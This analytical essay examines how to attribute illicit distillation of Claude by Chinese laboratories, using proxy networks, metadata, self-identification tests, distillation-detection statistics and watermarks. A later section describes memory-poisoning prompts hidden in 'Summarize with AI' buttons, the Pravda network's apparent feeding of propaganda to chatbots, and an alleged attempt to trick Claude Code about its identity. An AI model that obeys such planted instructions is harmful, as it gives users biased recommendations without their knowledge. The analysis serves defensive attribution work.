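Claude's users often explain their work to it in detail, which gives Anthropic evidence that victims of ordinary intrusions rarely have. Analysts investigating an intrusion can see what the intruder did from the commands, but they have to infer the purpose. A person who asks Claude for help may state the purpose, paste in the relevant code and describe what their employer plans to do with the result.

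The September report gives several examples. Alibaba used Claude to help develop internal infrastructure for building models and to research new model designs. SenseTime used it to write the software for its distillation project, then to launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu first tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees did this "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker", a motive that investigators could not have learned from a network address.

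Metadata can also identify individuals. In February Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not say which details matched. If the matches are sound, they link the accounts to employees of a particular company, which Mandiant could not fully do with the APT1 hackers. A match to senior staff also makes it less likely that a junior employee was acting alone.

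Suppose an account asks Claude to fix a training program, and the code contains the name of a model that a laboratory announces two months later. Suppose also that investigators find such a slip in 20% of the laboratory's campaigns and in 0.1% of campaigns by others, for instance because a former employee has taken the code elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200, which would raise a 10% prior probability that the laboratory ran the campaign to about 96%. Finding no slip would do little to clear the laboratory, since 80% of its campaigns would contain none.

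Anyone trying to frame the laboratory would need to know the name before the announcement, keep up the deception throughout the campaign, and hope that Anthropic noticed the planted clue among millions of requests. Internal details are therefore harder to fake than the header in Olympic Destroyer, which anybody could copy from an existing file. But such evidence may become less common, because Anthropic has now told the laboratories that metadata exposed their staff. They have a reason to remove it and to stop asking Claude for help with confidential work.

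Investigators also have to work out who wrote each part of a prompt. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, then saved answers for training. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. Some of the requests DeepSeek relayed came from an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry, and they included valid passwords for a government database. The operator was a DeepSeek customer and probably did not know that Claude was involved, but an analyst who read only the operator's text might conclude that a Russian official had opened an account with Anthropic. To identify DeepSeek, the analyst would need to separate the customer's words from anything DeepSeek had added when forwarding them.

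This evidence exists only if the provider keeps the text of requests. Anthropic describes a separate case in which a platform for life-science researchers used a service with zero data retention, which did not store the content of requests. The evidence also depends on what the model does. The mail-security firm's classifier only scores emails, so a person copying it has no reason to mention their plans in what they submit. The firm would have accounts, payments and timing to examine, but nothing like a request for help with a training run.

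### How transfer stations hide the customer

Many of the accounts in these cases belonged to transfer stations, which are grey-market proxies that resell access to AI models and hide the customer's identity. Qian (2026) describes how they work. The operator has a server outside China and a pool of accounts with Anthropic. A customer directs their software to this server instead of Anthropic's and pays in Chinese currency through WeChat or Alipay. The server forwards each request through one of the operator's accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic sees the server's address and the account's registration details, neither of which identifies the customer.

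The registration details may not identify the operator either. Separate businesses supply accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and some agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. An investigator who traced the face on an identity document might find someone who was paid a small sum and knows nothing about AI laboratories. If Anthropic bans an account, the suppliers can provide a replacement within hours.

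Access through a transfer station can cost as little as 10% of the official price. Operators save money by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several people and sometimes using stolen cards. Some also cheat customers by substituting a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 such proxies by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. In that audit, a service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the official version. Evidence that a laboratory paid a transfer station for Claude therefore doesn't prove that it received Claude's answers.

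The proxies' customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as companies. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread this market by treating the proxies as if a few laboratories had designed them for extraction. Uren calls the distillation campaigns "just an offshoot" of a much larger trade. SCSP cautions that a relay's presence does not show that every customer is distilling a model.

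Anthropic's findings are compatible with this picture. In February, the company described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic thought the mixing was meant to make detection harder. A transfer station with ordinary customers would produce the same mixture without any intent to hide, although a laboratory would still benefit from it.

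### Shared pools and purchased transcripts

When several laboratories use the same pool of accounts, investigators can blame the wrong laboratory. Anthropic found that some accounts in the pools Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who identified Alibaba from a few revealing prompts and then attributed the whole pool to it would also have blamed it for its rivals' requests.

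Suppose a pool sends 10 million requests. Prompt content ties 2 million of them to laboratory A and 500,000 to laboratory B, while the other 7.5 million contain nothing distinctive. Laboratory A could be responsible for between 2 million and 9.5 million. Investigators might narrow the range by checking the unidentified requests for A's habitual wording or working hours, but some of those requests probably came from ordinary customers. Anthropic has not explained how it divided the traffic in shared pools, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Alibaba's 151 million it identified directly.

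To stop the traffic, Anthropic can ban every account in a fraudulent pool without knowing who sent which request. It needs to divide the traffic among companies more carefully if it wants to tell Congress how much each one took.

Attribution is harder when a company buys transcripts instead of querying the model itself. SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. People had used Claude through intermediaries, such as routing services and third-party applications, which recorded the conversations and sold them. The accounts in Anthropic's logs would lead to those people or to the intermediary. SenseTime could have trained on the transcripts without sending Claude any of the requests.

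When Qian wrote in May, Chinese developers commonly claimed that such records were being sold systematically. Nobody had verified the claim, though collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source were already available online. The SenseTime case is an example with a named buyer. Anthropic does not say how it learned about the purchases. SenseTime may have exposed them by using Claude to write the distillation software. If so, a more careful buyer might have escaped notice.

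The division of labour resembles the Storm-2139 case, where different people created the tools, supplied access and made the images. An investigator may need to name separate parties as the collector of the transcripts, the seller and the laboratory that trained on them. Any of them could reasonably be called an "attacker", depending on what each one knew.

### What "high confidence" covers

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to specific laboratories with high confidence, but it has not defined "high confidence". Of the public cases, the DeepSeek attribution comes closest to Sophos's standard for high confidence, because Anthropic described shared payments, coordinated traffic and metadata that led to individual researchers, and OpenAI separately reported accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Even for this case, Anthropic has not published the alternatives it considered.

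Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the transcripts to distil Claude's abilities into its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. This claim needs more evidence than the identity of whoever sent the requests, because the training would have taken place on computers that Anthropic cannot normally see. Prompts about the training pipeline could reveal a good deal about it, but a plan to use data is weaker evidence than a record of its use. Tests on the finished models could provide a separate check.

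Anthropic used softer language about a transfer station that it says MiniMax built through a shell company. The shell company has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose the relationship. Its service sells access only to Anthropic and OpenAI models, not to MiniMax's own or any other Chinese models. Anthropic wrote that this evidence "suggests" MiniMax created the service to harvest conversations for training.

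The choice of models is weak evidence of that purpose. People in China can use Chinese models without a transfer station, so an operator who wanted only to make money would also have good reason to focus on American ones. MiniMax's ownership of the service would be much stronger evidence, since a company that trains models has an obvious use for the conversations. But Anthropic states that MiniMax owns the service without explaining how it established this. Evidence that the service had sent its logs to MiniMax's training team would support the accusation more directly than the list of models on sale.

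### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Critics object that Anthropic is asking people to trust evidence they cannot see. SCSP describes the counts as providers' allegations that have not been independently verified. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that in July 2026 researchers raised a similar objection to US government claims about the Kimi K3 model.

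Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its findings to make the evidence widely available, but it only described the evidence and did not release the underlying records. The September report lists domains and a network address for a network of fake dating apps but gives no comparable indicators for the distillation campaigns. The published account counts are also hard to reconcile, because the June letter attributes almost 25,000 accounts to the Alibaba campaign, while the September report describes one pool of nearly 5,000 and a second of unstated size.

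Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that Anthropic accused Alibaba while preparing to go public and asking Congress for tighter export controls on computing power. The effect on the offering was uncertain. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told Osmonbekov that the accusation might make Anthropic look strategically important, but thought investors would worry more about how easily rivals could copy its product. Anthropic's policy interest is clearer, because it argued in its February disclosure that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports.

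Chinese state media made the same point more bluntly. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, said that the allegations were an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and that distillation was common throughout the industry. Tian is hardly neutral, since Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. Fortune (2026) also asked where theft ends and standard practice begins. The answer matters in judging whether a company did wrong, but it does not help establish who controlled the accounts.

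Anthropic has good reasons for withholding the raw records. The relayed conversations contain names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people who never knowingly used Claude. A full list of the revealing metadata would show the laboratories what to hide next time. The IP addresses would be less useful to the public than those in a malware report, because they belong to proxies that their operators soon replace. Anthropic has instead shared technical indicators privately with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

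OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot give Anthropic's accusations some outside support, although OpenAI also competes with these laboratories. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names five of the seven laboratories that Anthropic accused. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). But the accusers' agreement adds little evidence if OpenAI and the agencies relied on indicators that Anthropic had sent them.

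The accuser's interests may also affect which cases become public. A Chinese laboratory has to disguise its location to use Claude, and the disguise attracts attention. A distiller in a country where Anthropic sells access could open ordinary accounts under a plausible business name. Google found that extraction attempts come from companies and researchers worldwide, which suggests that such distillers exist. The seven named laboratories are therefore a poor guide to how common illicit distillation is in different countries, even if every accusation is correct.

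An independent auditor could check the attributions without publishing private conversations by drawing a random sample of exchanges from each shared pool and seeing how many Anthropic could tie to the named laboratory, and by what evidence. Zhipu's employees also targeted a model from a different US company. As a further check, that company could compare its logs with Anthropic's for matching tasks, times and accounts.

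## Evidence in the copied model

A suspect's finished model can support or weaken an attribution based on traffic records. If Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers, as Anthropic says, Qwen may have traits it would otherwise lack, and outsiders can look for some of them without seeing Anthropic's logs.

Comparing the parameters of two models can show whether one was copied from the other. If someone steals a model file, or adapts a public model and releases it under a new name, many of the parameters may still match. A distilled model is trained on text from the other model and has its own parameters, so there may be nothing to match. Owners can also hide a mark in their model's parameters, but Chang, Elsahar and colleagues point out in *Watermark Basins* (2026) that this helps only if the suspect's model is a copy of the marked one.

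### Models that give another company's name

In July 2026 researchers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 who it was, with no other instructions. It answered "Claude" in four of ten runs, according to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, and none of the other six models in the test gave a wrong name. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of copying Claude, so the answers appear to support that accusation.

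But models often misidentify themselves. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports a survey of 102 models, 38 of which gave another model's name at least once. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said in one answer that it was ChatGPT and in another that DeepSeek had developed it. Text on the internet associates AI assistants with a few famous names, and a model may repeat one if its developers have not taught it its own name thoroughly. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models which misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

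Models from laboratories that nobody has accused can serve as a control group. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models, and 11 named the wrong developer. Four of those 11 named Anthropic. They came from AllenAI, ByteDance, Mistral and Prime Intellect, none of which is among the seven laboratories that Anthropic accused. The rate among unaccused models was therefore at least 4 in 41, or about 10%. Even if every model distilled from Claude named Anthropic, the likelihood ratio would be no more than about 10, which would raise a 10% prior probability of distillation to 53%.

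This calculation assumes that the four laboratories had not distilled Claude themselves. ByteDance is a promising control because its founder is said to have barred researchers from distilling rivals' models (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

A model trained on Claude's answers may identify as Claude even if the laboratory deletes every mention of Claude from the training data. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and discarded any that named a model or laboratory. Open models fine-tuned on the remaining answers often began to identify as GPT or Claude. Unlabelled Claude text from the public web might have the same effect, so the experiment does not make a model's use of the wrong name much better evidence of an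 attack.

The evidence can also disappear. Three days after the first test, Kimi K3 gave its own name ten times out of ten, and the researchers suspected that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Investigators need to save the answers when they first see them, with the date, the exact question and the settings.

### Similar style and shared mistakes

The same researchers counted verbal habits in the models' answers to questions that tempted them to lie. GLM 5.2 is Zhipu's model.

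| Habit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to be direct with you" and similar phrases | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| "Genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% |
| Em dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% |

Kimi K3 used Claude's most distinctive phrase about as often as GLM did, and its punctuation was close to GPT-5.2's. These results do not support Anthropic's accusation, but they are weak evidence against it because the researchers picked the writing habits by hand and measured them in one kind of conversation. Moonshot could also have trained Kimi on Claude's code and reasoning, then taught it a different tone.

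General measures of similarity are unreliable too. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 19 small student models on the answers of three teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. By comparing the meaning of the answers, they identified the teacher for all seven students of a Llama model, one of the six students of a Qwen model, and none of the six students of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

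Shared mistakes can be better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because models trained separately often give the same correct answers. But two models may also have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

### Testing whether a model learned from another's answers

Rawat and colleagues got much better results by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They gave both versions the same text from a candidate teacher and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the text more easily:

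score = loss of earlier version − loss of suspect.

Suppose the loss between versions falls from 1.20 to 0.90 on one teacher's answers and from 1.10 to 1.00 on another's, giving scores of 0.30 and 0.10. The suspect predicts the first teacher's answers only slightly better than the second's, but it has improved far more on the first teacher's, which suggests that it trained on those answers. This comparison identified the right teacher for all 19 students.

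In a real case, the true teacher may not be among the candidates. The researchers therefore also tested whether the leading candidate was far enough ahead. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption the test tries to reject, is that its average lead over the runner-up, δ, is no larger than a threshold, τ. They set τ using models whose history they knew. The test statistic is

t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N),

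where N is the number of test questions and s measures how much the lead varies between them. With a lead of 0.20, a threshold of 0.07, a variation of 0.5 and 200 questions, t is about 3.7. If the null hypothesis were true, a result this high would occur less than once in 5,000 tests. The researchers also corrected for having chosen the best of several candidates, and required two sets of questions to point to the same teacher.

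| Models tested | Teacher detected | Wrong teacher named after the true one was removed |
|---|---|---|
| New students of teachers used to set the threshold | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Students of a teacher not used to set the threshold | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

In all five errors, the test identified the wrong model as the student's teacher, which could lead to a false accusation. A company investigating copies of its own model could reduce this risk by distilling that model into several small ones and using them to set the test's threshold.

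The test also needs a suitable earlier version of the suspect, a way to measure the suspect's loss on chosen text, and the teacher's full reasoning. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, they failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Anthropic can supply Claude's full reasoning for its own tests, but outsiders who see only answers or summaries would struggle to repeat those tests.

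*Poster* (2026) describes a preliminary version of a test for whether a suspect model was trained on a teacher model's reasoning. The researchers trained some models on the teacher's reasoning and others independently as controls, then calculated which group the suspect more closely resembled. The two groups separated completely, though real training histories are less clear-cut.

Another method could connect a model to particular traffic. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether given questions were in a model's distillation data. On one dataset, a question from the training data scored higher than one outside it 85.5% of the time. Anthropic could run this kind of test on a suspect's model, comparing questions logged from a suspicious pool of accounts with similar questions from customers it trusts. If the model reacted differently to thousands of unpublished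 questions from the suspicious pool, training on ordinary web pages would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### Watermarks that survive training

A company can make detection easier by watermarking its model's answers. When several words would fit equally well, a language model normally chooses among them at random. A watermarking system instead uses a secret key and the preceding words to make the choice. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can check whether a long text contains more of the expected choices than chance would produce.

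*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in the new model, which the paper calls "radioactivity". *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that the trace can be clear even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. The probability of so strong a result arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

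Chang and colleagues, at Meta, developed a newer test that needs only the suspect's answers. Its null hypothesis is that those answers contain no information about the owner's key. The owner generates sample text with the real key and with 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers. A separate small model then converts the suspect's answers and each sample into gradients, and the test measures how closely they align after removing the patterns that unmarked models share. The test statistic is the real key's rank among the decoys:

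p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 1,000.

If the real key comes first, p is 0.001. If four decoys match or beat it, p is 0.005.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of 1,200 distilled models when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. All the distilled models had 8.2 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates for the largest commercial models may differ.

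The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples had the watermark. For models distilled on mathematics, it found almost nothing when the researchers asked about code or held ordinary conversations. Further training on unmarked reasoning examples reduced detection to about the false positive rate. But another test, with access to the model's parameters and the original transcripts, still detected 82–97% of those models at a false positive rate of 1%. Anthropic may have the transcripts in its logs, so it could try such a test if a suspect publishes its model's parameters.

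*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a mark designed to survive distillation. Its experiments compared the mark with an older watermark that favours a secret list of words. When both reduced the quality of the teacher's answers by the same amount, the new mark was easier to detect in the student.

Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) that future Claude models would watermark their text. This was too late to mark the answers that Alibaba allegedly collected from May to July. Older models are receiving the watermark too, but some may not apply it reliably if a customer changes certain settings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Code contains less of the watermark because it has fewer interchangeable words.

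The watermark does not identify customers. Separate keys for each account, similar to the marked copies that can help trace an evasion attack, would fail if a laboratory spread its requests evenly over 5,000 accounts. Each key would then mark only 0.02% of the laboratory's transcripts, far too little for Chang and colleagues' test. Giving a whole suspicious pool its own key would be more practical. If investigators later found that key in a laboratory's model, they could link the model to the pool, but not to a particular customer of the pool.

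### When the rival's text came from the web

A model can learn from Claude without its developers contacting Anthropic. People publish articles, forum answers and software written with Claude, and a laboratory that collects public web pages will collect some of this text. Its next model may use Claude's phrases, predict Claude's answers more easily, and occasionally call itself Claude. This is the main innocent explanation for a positive result, and it becomes more plausible as the share of AI-written text on the web grows.

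A control group helps because web text affects many laboratories at once. Suppose an accused model's similarity score with Claude rises by 0.20 between two versions, while the scores of unaccused laboratories' models rise by an average of 0.15 over the same period. Only the remaining 0.05 needs another explanation, and it may be within the normal variation between laboratories.

Investigators can also rank the suspect against the controls, using the same formula as for the decoy keys. If the suspect scores higher than all 19 controls, p is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. If three controls match or beat it, p is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20. A p of 0.01 would require 99 comparable models, and there are not that many independent laboratories.

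The controls should come from the same period as the suspect model and have similar training in language and subject matter. If a control had secretly been trained on Claude's outputs, it would raise the baseline and make a suspect model trained the same way look normal. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt's tests of Kimi K3 included a Qwen model and a GPT model, neither of which gave Claude's name in 48 attempts. Qwen is an awkward control because Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude into later Qwen versions. If the tested version had also been trained on Claude's outputs, its result would show only that a model can learn from Claude without giving Claude's name.

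A test by Rawat and colleagues shows why controls matter. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual text characters more often than other models do, and student models trained on o1's answers inherit a measurable preference for them. The effect was statistically significant in all four students, with sizes from 0.057 to 0.073. It was also significant in three of Google's Gemma models, which the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, but there it was at most 0.037. An investigator who looked only at statistical significance might have accused Google of copying o1. The size of the effect separated the two groups, although the test used only 100 questions.

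Watermark tests are less vulnerable to this problem, since nobody is likely to reproduce a secret key's pattern by accident. But a laboratory can collect watermarked text from the web. Chang and colleagues' test would probably miss a small amount of it, which protects innocent laboratories but also lets a distiller avoid detection by diluting the stolen transcripts. A more sensitive test would catch more distillers but also wrongly flag more laboratories that collected the text innocently.

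### From two linked models to a responsible party

Suppose investigators estimate from traffic records that there is a 90% chance a laboratory trained its model on watermarked answers. If a test detects 79% of such models and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 790 and would make the conclusion almost certain. A negative result would reduce the probability to about 65%, or to about 83% if the test detected only 45% of such models. If the laboratory had continued training on unmarked data, a negative result would mean very little.

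Even a correct positive result shows only that one model learned, directly or indirectly, from another's output, not who queried the original. The laboratory that trained the second model may have used its own accounts, hired someone to collect the answers, or bought transcripts, as SenseTime did. It may also have downloaded a public dataset, such as the DeepSeek-R1 answers used to train s1.1-32B, one of the seven public models in Rawat and colleagues' experiment.

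Two models may also be linked through a third. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the closest candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and a preview of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. But DeepSeek-R1 showed possible signs of learning from OpenAI's o1, so the resemblance could have started at OpenAI. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, called this conclusion highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison.

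A positive result also does not show that anyone broke the rules. DeepSeek itself made the other six public models using its own model's answers, and Anthropic describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method". To find out whether a laboratory had permission, investigators need the licence or contract that covered the answers and the account records showing how the laboratory obtained them.

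## Intent, state involvement and the public naming of an actor

After investigators identify who planted a document or queried a model, they still have to decide whether that person intended an attack and whether someone else ordered it. They also have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for what the victim wants to do next. Most of these questions belong to Rid and Buchanan's strategic level, where uncertainty is greatest.

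### Was it an attack?

Bad data can corrupt a model without anyone intending it. Suppose 300 employees of the mail-security firm's customers report a genuine supplier's invoice as phishing because its new design looks odd. After the next retraining, the classifier blocks the supplier's mail. An attacker with 300 stolen accounts could send the same reports and produce the same model. Traceback would identify the responsible reports in both cases, but not whether they were sent by mistake or as an attack.

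Evidence of intent has to come from the circumstances. Employees who report an invoice by mistake have usually received it, and they report it at different times from their own computers. Reports from accounts that never received the invoice, all sent within ten minutes from one network address, are hard to explain innocently. Concealment also suggests intent. For example, few people accidentally create a web page with text that a model can read but a person cannot see.

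Ordinary promotion can be hard to distinguish from an attack because both are deliberate. Businesses have long written web pages to rank well in search engines, and some now write pages that they hope chatbots will quote. A shop that publishes clear, accurate product descriptions for this purpose is not attacking anyone, but one that hides an instruction to recommend its products is trying to change a model's behaviour without the user's knowledge. A company that publishes 500 flattering reviews under invented names falls between these cases. It clearly intends to influence readers, but investigators would need more evidence to show that it was also targeting models.

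### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In *Portal Kombat* (2024), VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, linked the sites through their shared technical features and identified TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as involved in creating them. This is conventional attribution from infrastructure to an operator, and it does not establish who, if anyone, instructed or paid TigerWeb.

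The network's purpose is much less certain. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites might exist to feed propaganda to language models, which it called "LLM grooming". The sites published millions of articles a year but were awkward for people to use and attracted few readers. That fits an operation aimed at machines, but it also fits an operator who copies articles automatically because it is cheap, wants to fill search results, or needs a large number of articles to impress a sponsor.

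NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. But Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that chatbots mostly cited these sites when better sources had little information on the subject. The choice of questions may account for much of the difference, since few reliable pages may cover an obscure false claim.

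Neither result shows what the operators intended, because propaganda written for people can end up in a chatbot's answers, and an attempt to poison chatbots can fail. NewsGuard also pointed to John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who said in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that the idea was circulating among pro-Russian propagandists, but he was not speaking for TigerWeb.

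Investigators could look for evidence that would be unlikely if the sites were meant for human readers. For example, the sites might serve different text to AI companies' data-collection programs than to browsers, or the operators might test chatbots after each batch of articles and adjust the next one. An internal instruction to target chatbots would be stronger evidence. Until such evidence appears, investigators can reasonably name TigerWeb as an operator of the sites while treating the poisoning of chatbots as one possible aim.

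### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft described a case with much clearer evidence of purpose in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026). Some AI assistants store facts about a user for later conversations. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that opened an assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the text included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

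Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. If an assistant followed the prompt, a user who clicked a summary button once might later receive a biased recommendation without knowing why. Free tools could generate the buttons, so the technique required little skill.

The beneficiary was visible because the instruction had to name it, but a beneficiary is not always the culprit. Bursztein's spammers, for example, boosted other people's content, and a rival could email instructions praising a company in order to embarrass it. A button on the company's own website is much better evidence of its involvement, because an outsider would have to break into the site to put it there. An investigator would still want to know who chose the wording, since a marketing agency or a ready-made plug-in might have added the instruction without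 the company's managers understanding what it did.

Microsoft treats the practice as poisoning, while the companies might call it marketing. The wording shows that somebody wanted to influence the assistant's later answers, so the disagreement is about whether that was acceptable. The strongest argument against it is that the button offered a summary and hid its other purpose. A button labelled "Save us as a preferred source" would have the same effect with the user's consent.

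### The memo and the advisory

Illicit distillation is hard to explain as an accident, because it involves opening thousands of accounts under false names. The dispute is mainly about whether the practice is wrongful and what part the Chinese government plays in it.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology official, told federal agencies in a memo that the US government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PC Gamer, which cites the Financial Times. "Principally based in China" describes where the entities are, and a company can be in China without acting for the state. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* changed the phrase to "China-backed actors", which implies state support.

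On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI published a much more detailed accusation in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". For most of the companies, they listed the models allegedly copied and the skills sought. MiniMax, for example, allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

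### Sources and confidence

Under ICD 203, US intelligence analysts should describe their sources and explain how certain they are. The advisory is guidance for companies, and CISA is not an intelligence agency, so ICD 203 may not have applied to it. The directive is still a useful standard for judging an accusation by the NSA and FBI.

The agencies express uncertainty about the Chinese government's knowledge. If "likely" has its ICD 203 meaning, they put the probability at 55–80%. But they state the accusations against the companies as facts. In the summary and the profiles of DeepSeek and Moonshot, they give no confidence level and do not say whether a particular claim rests on an AI company's logs, intercepted communications or an informant. The only document they cite there is DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which they use to dispute its training costs.

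Some of the U.S. agencies' evidence seems to come from companies that had already made the same accusations. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies cite industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. They also repeat what Anthropic said in February about how quickly MiniMax switched to a new Claude model. Neither detail independently confirms Anthropic's findings.

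Other details must have come from another source, because Anthropic did not name StepFun in its public disclosures and cannot normally see requests to Gemini or Grok. The agencies' claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. In its September report, Anthropic states that only one illicit distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. If that attempt was the one case, the agencies had evidence that Anthropic lacked, counted cases differently, or were mistaken.

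The list of 18 models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and under its popular name, "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers without a false account or a proxy, so its presence on the list is not evidence of unauthorised access.

The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone cannot support it. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 151 billion tokens, or about 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. That could still matter a great deal, because a small amount of carefully chosen reasoning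 data can greatly improve a model late in its training. To show that distillation was the core of a company's work, the agencies would need evidence of how well its models performed without the copied data.

### The dates in the DeepSeek profile

The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve models came out.

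| Model on the list | Public release | Available before R1's release? | Available by the end of June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | No | No |
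| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of the problem. When NIST compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-5 and other American models, it tested the original R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in late May 2025 and V3.1 in August. If the agencies meant every version of R1 and V3, DeepSeek could have used answers from Claude 3.7 for R1-0528 and from Grok 4 for V3.1. GPT-5 came out two weeks before V3.1, which left little time to use its answers. DeepSeek could have used answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 only for a later release, such as V3.2 in December.

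This does not explain the collection dates. Unless DeepSeek had secret early access, it could not have collected answers in mid-2025 from a model that Anthropic released at the end of September. The agencies may have meant "late 2025", or may have combined the targets of several campaigns into one list. The MiniMax profile has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for M2, but MiniMax released M2 about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Again, a later version of M2 could explain this.

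SecureWorld and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* both summarised the DeepSeek list without commenting on the dates. In mid-October, the NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page marked some other documents as updated, but not this one.

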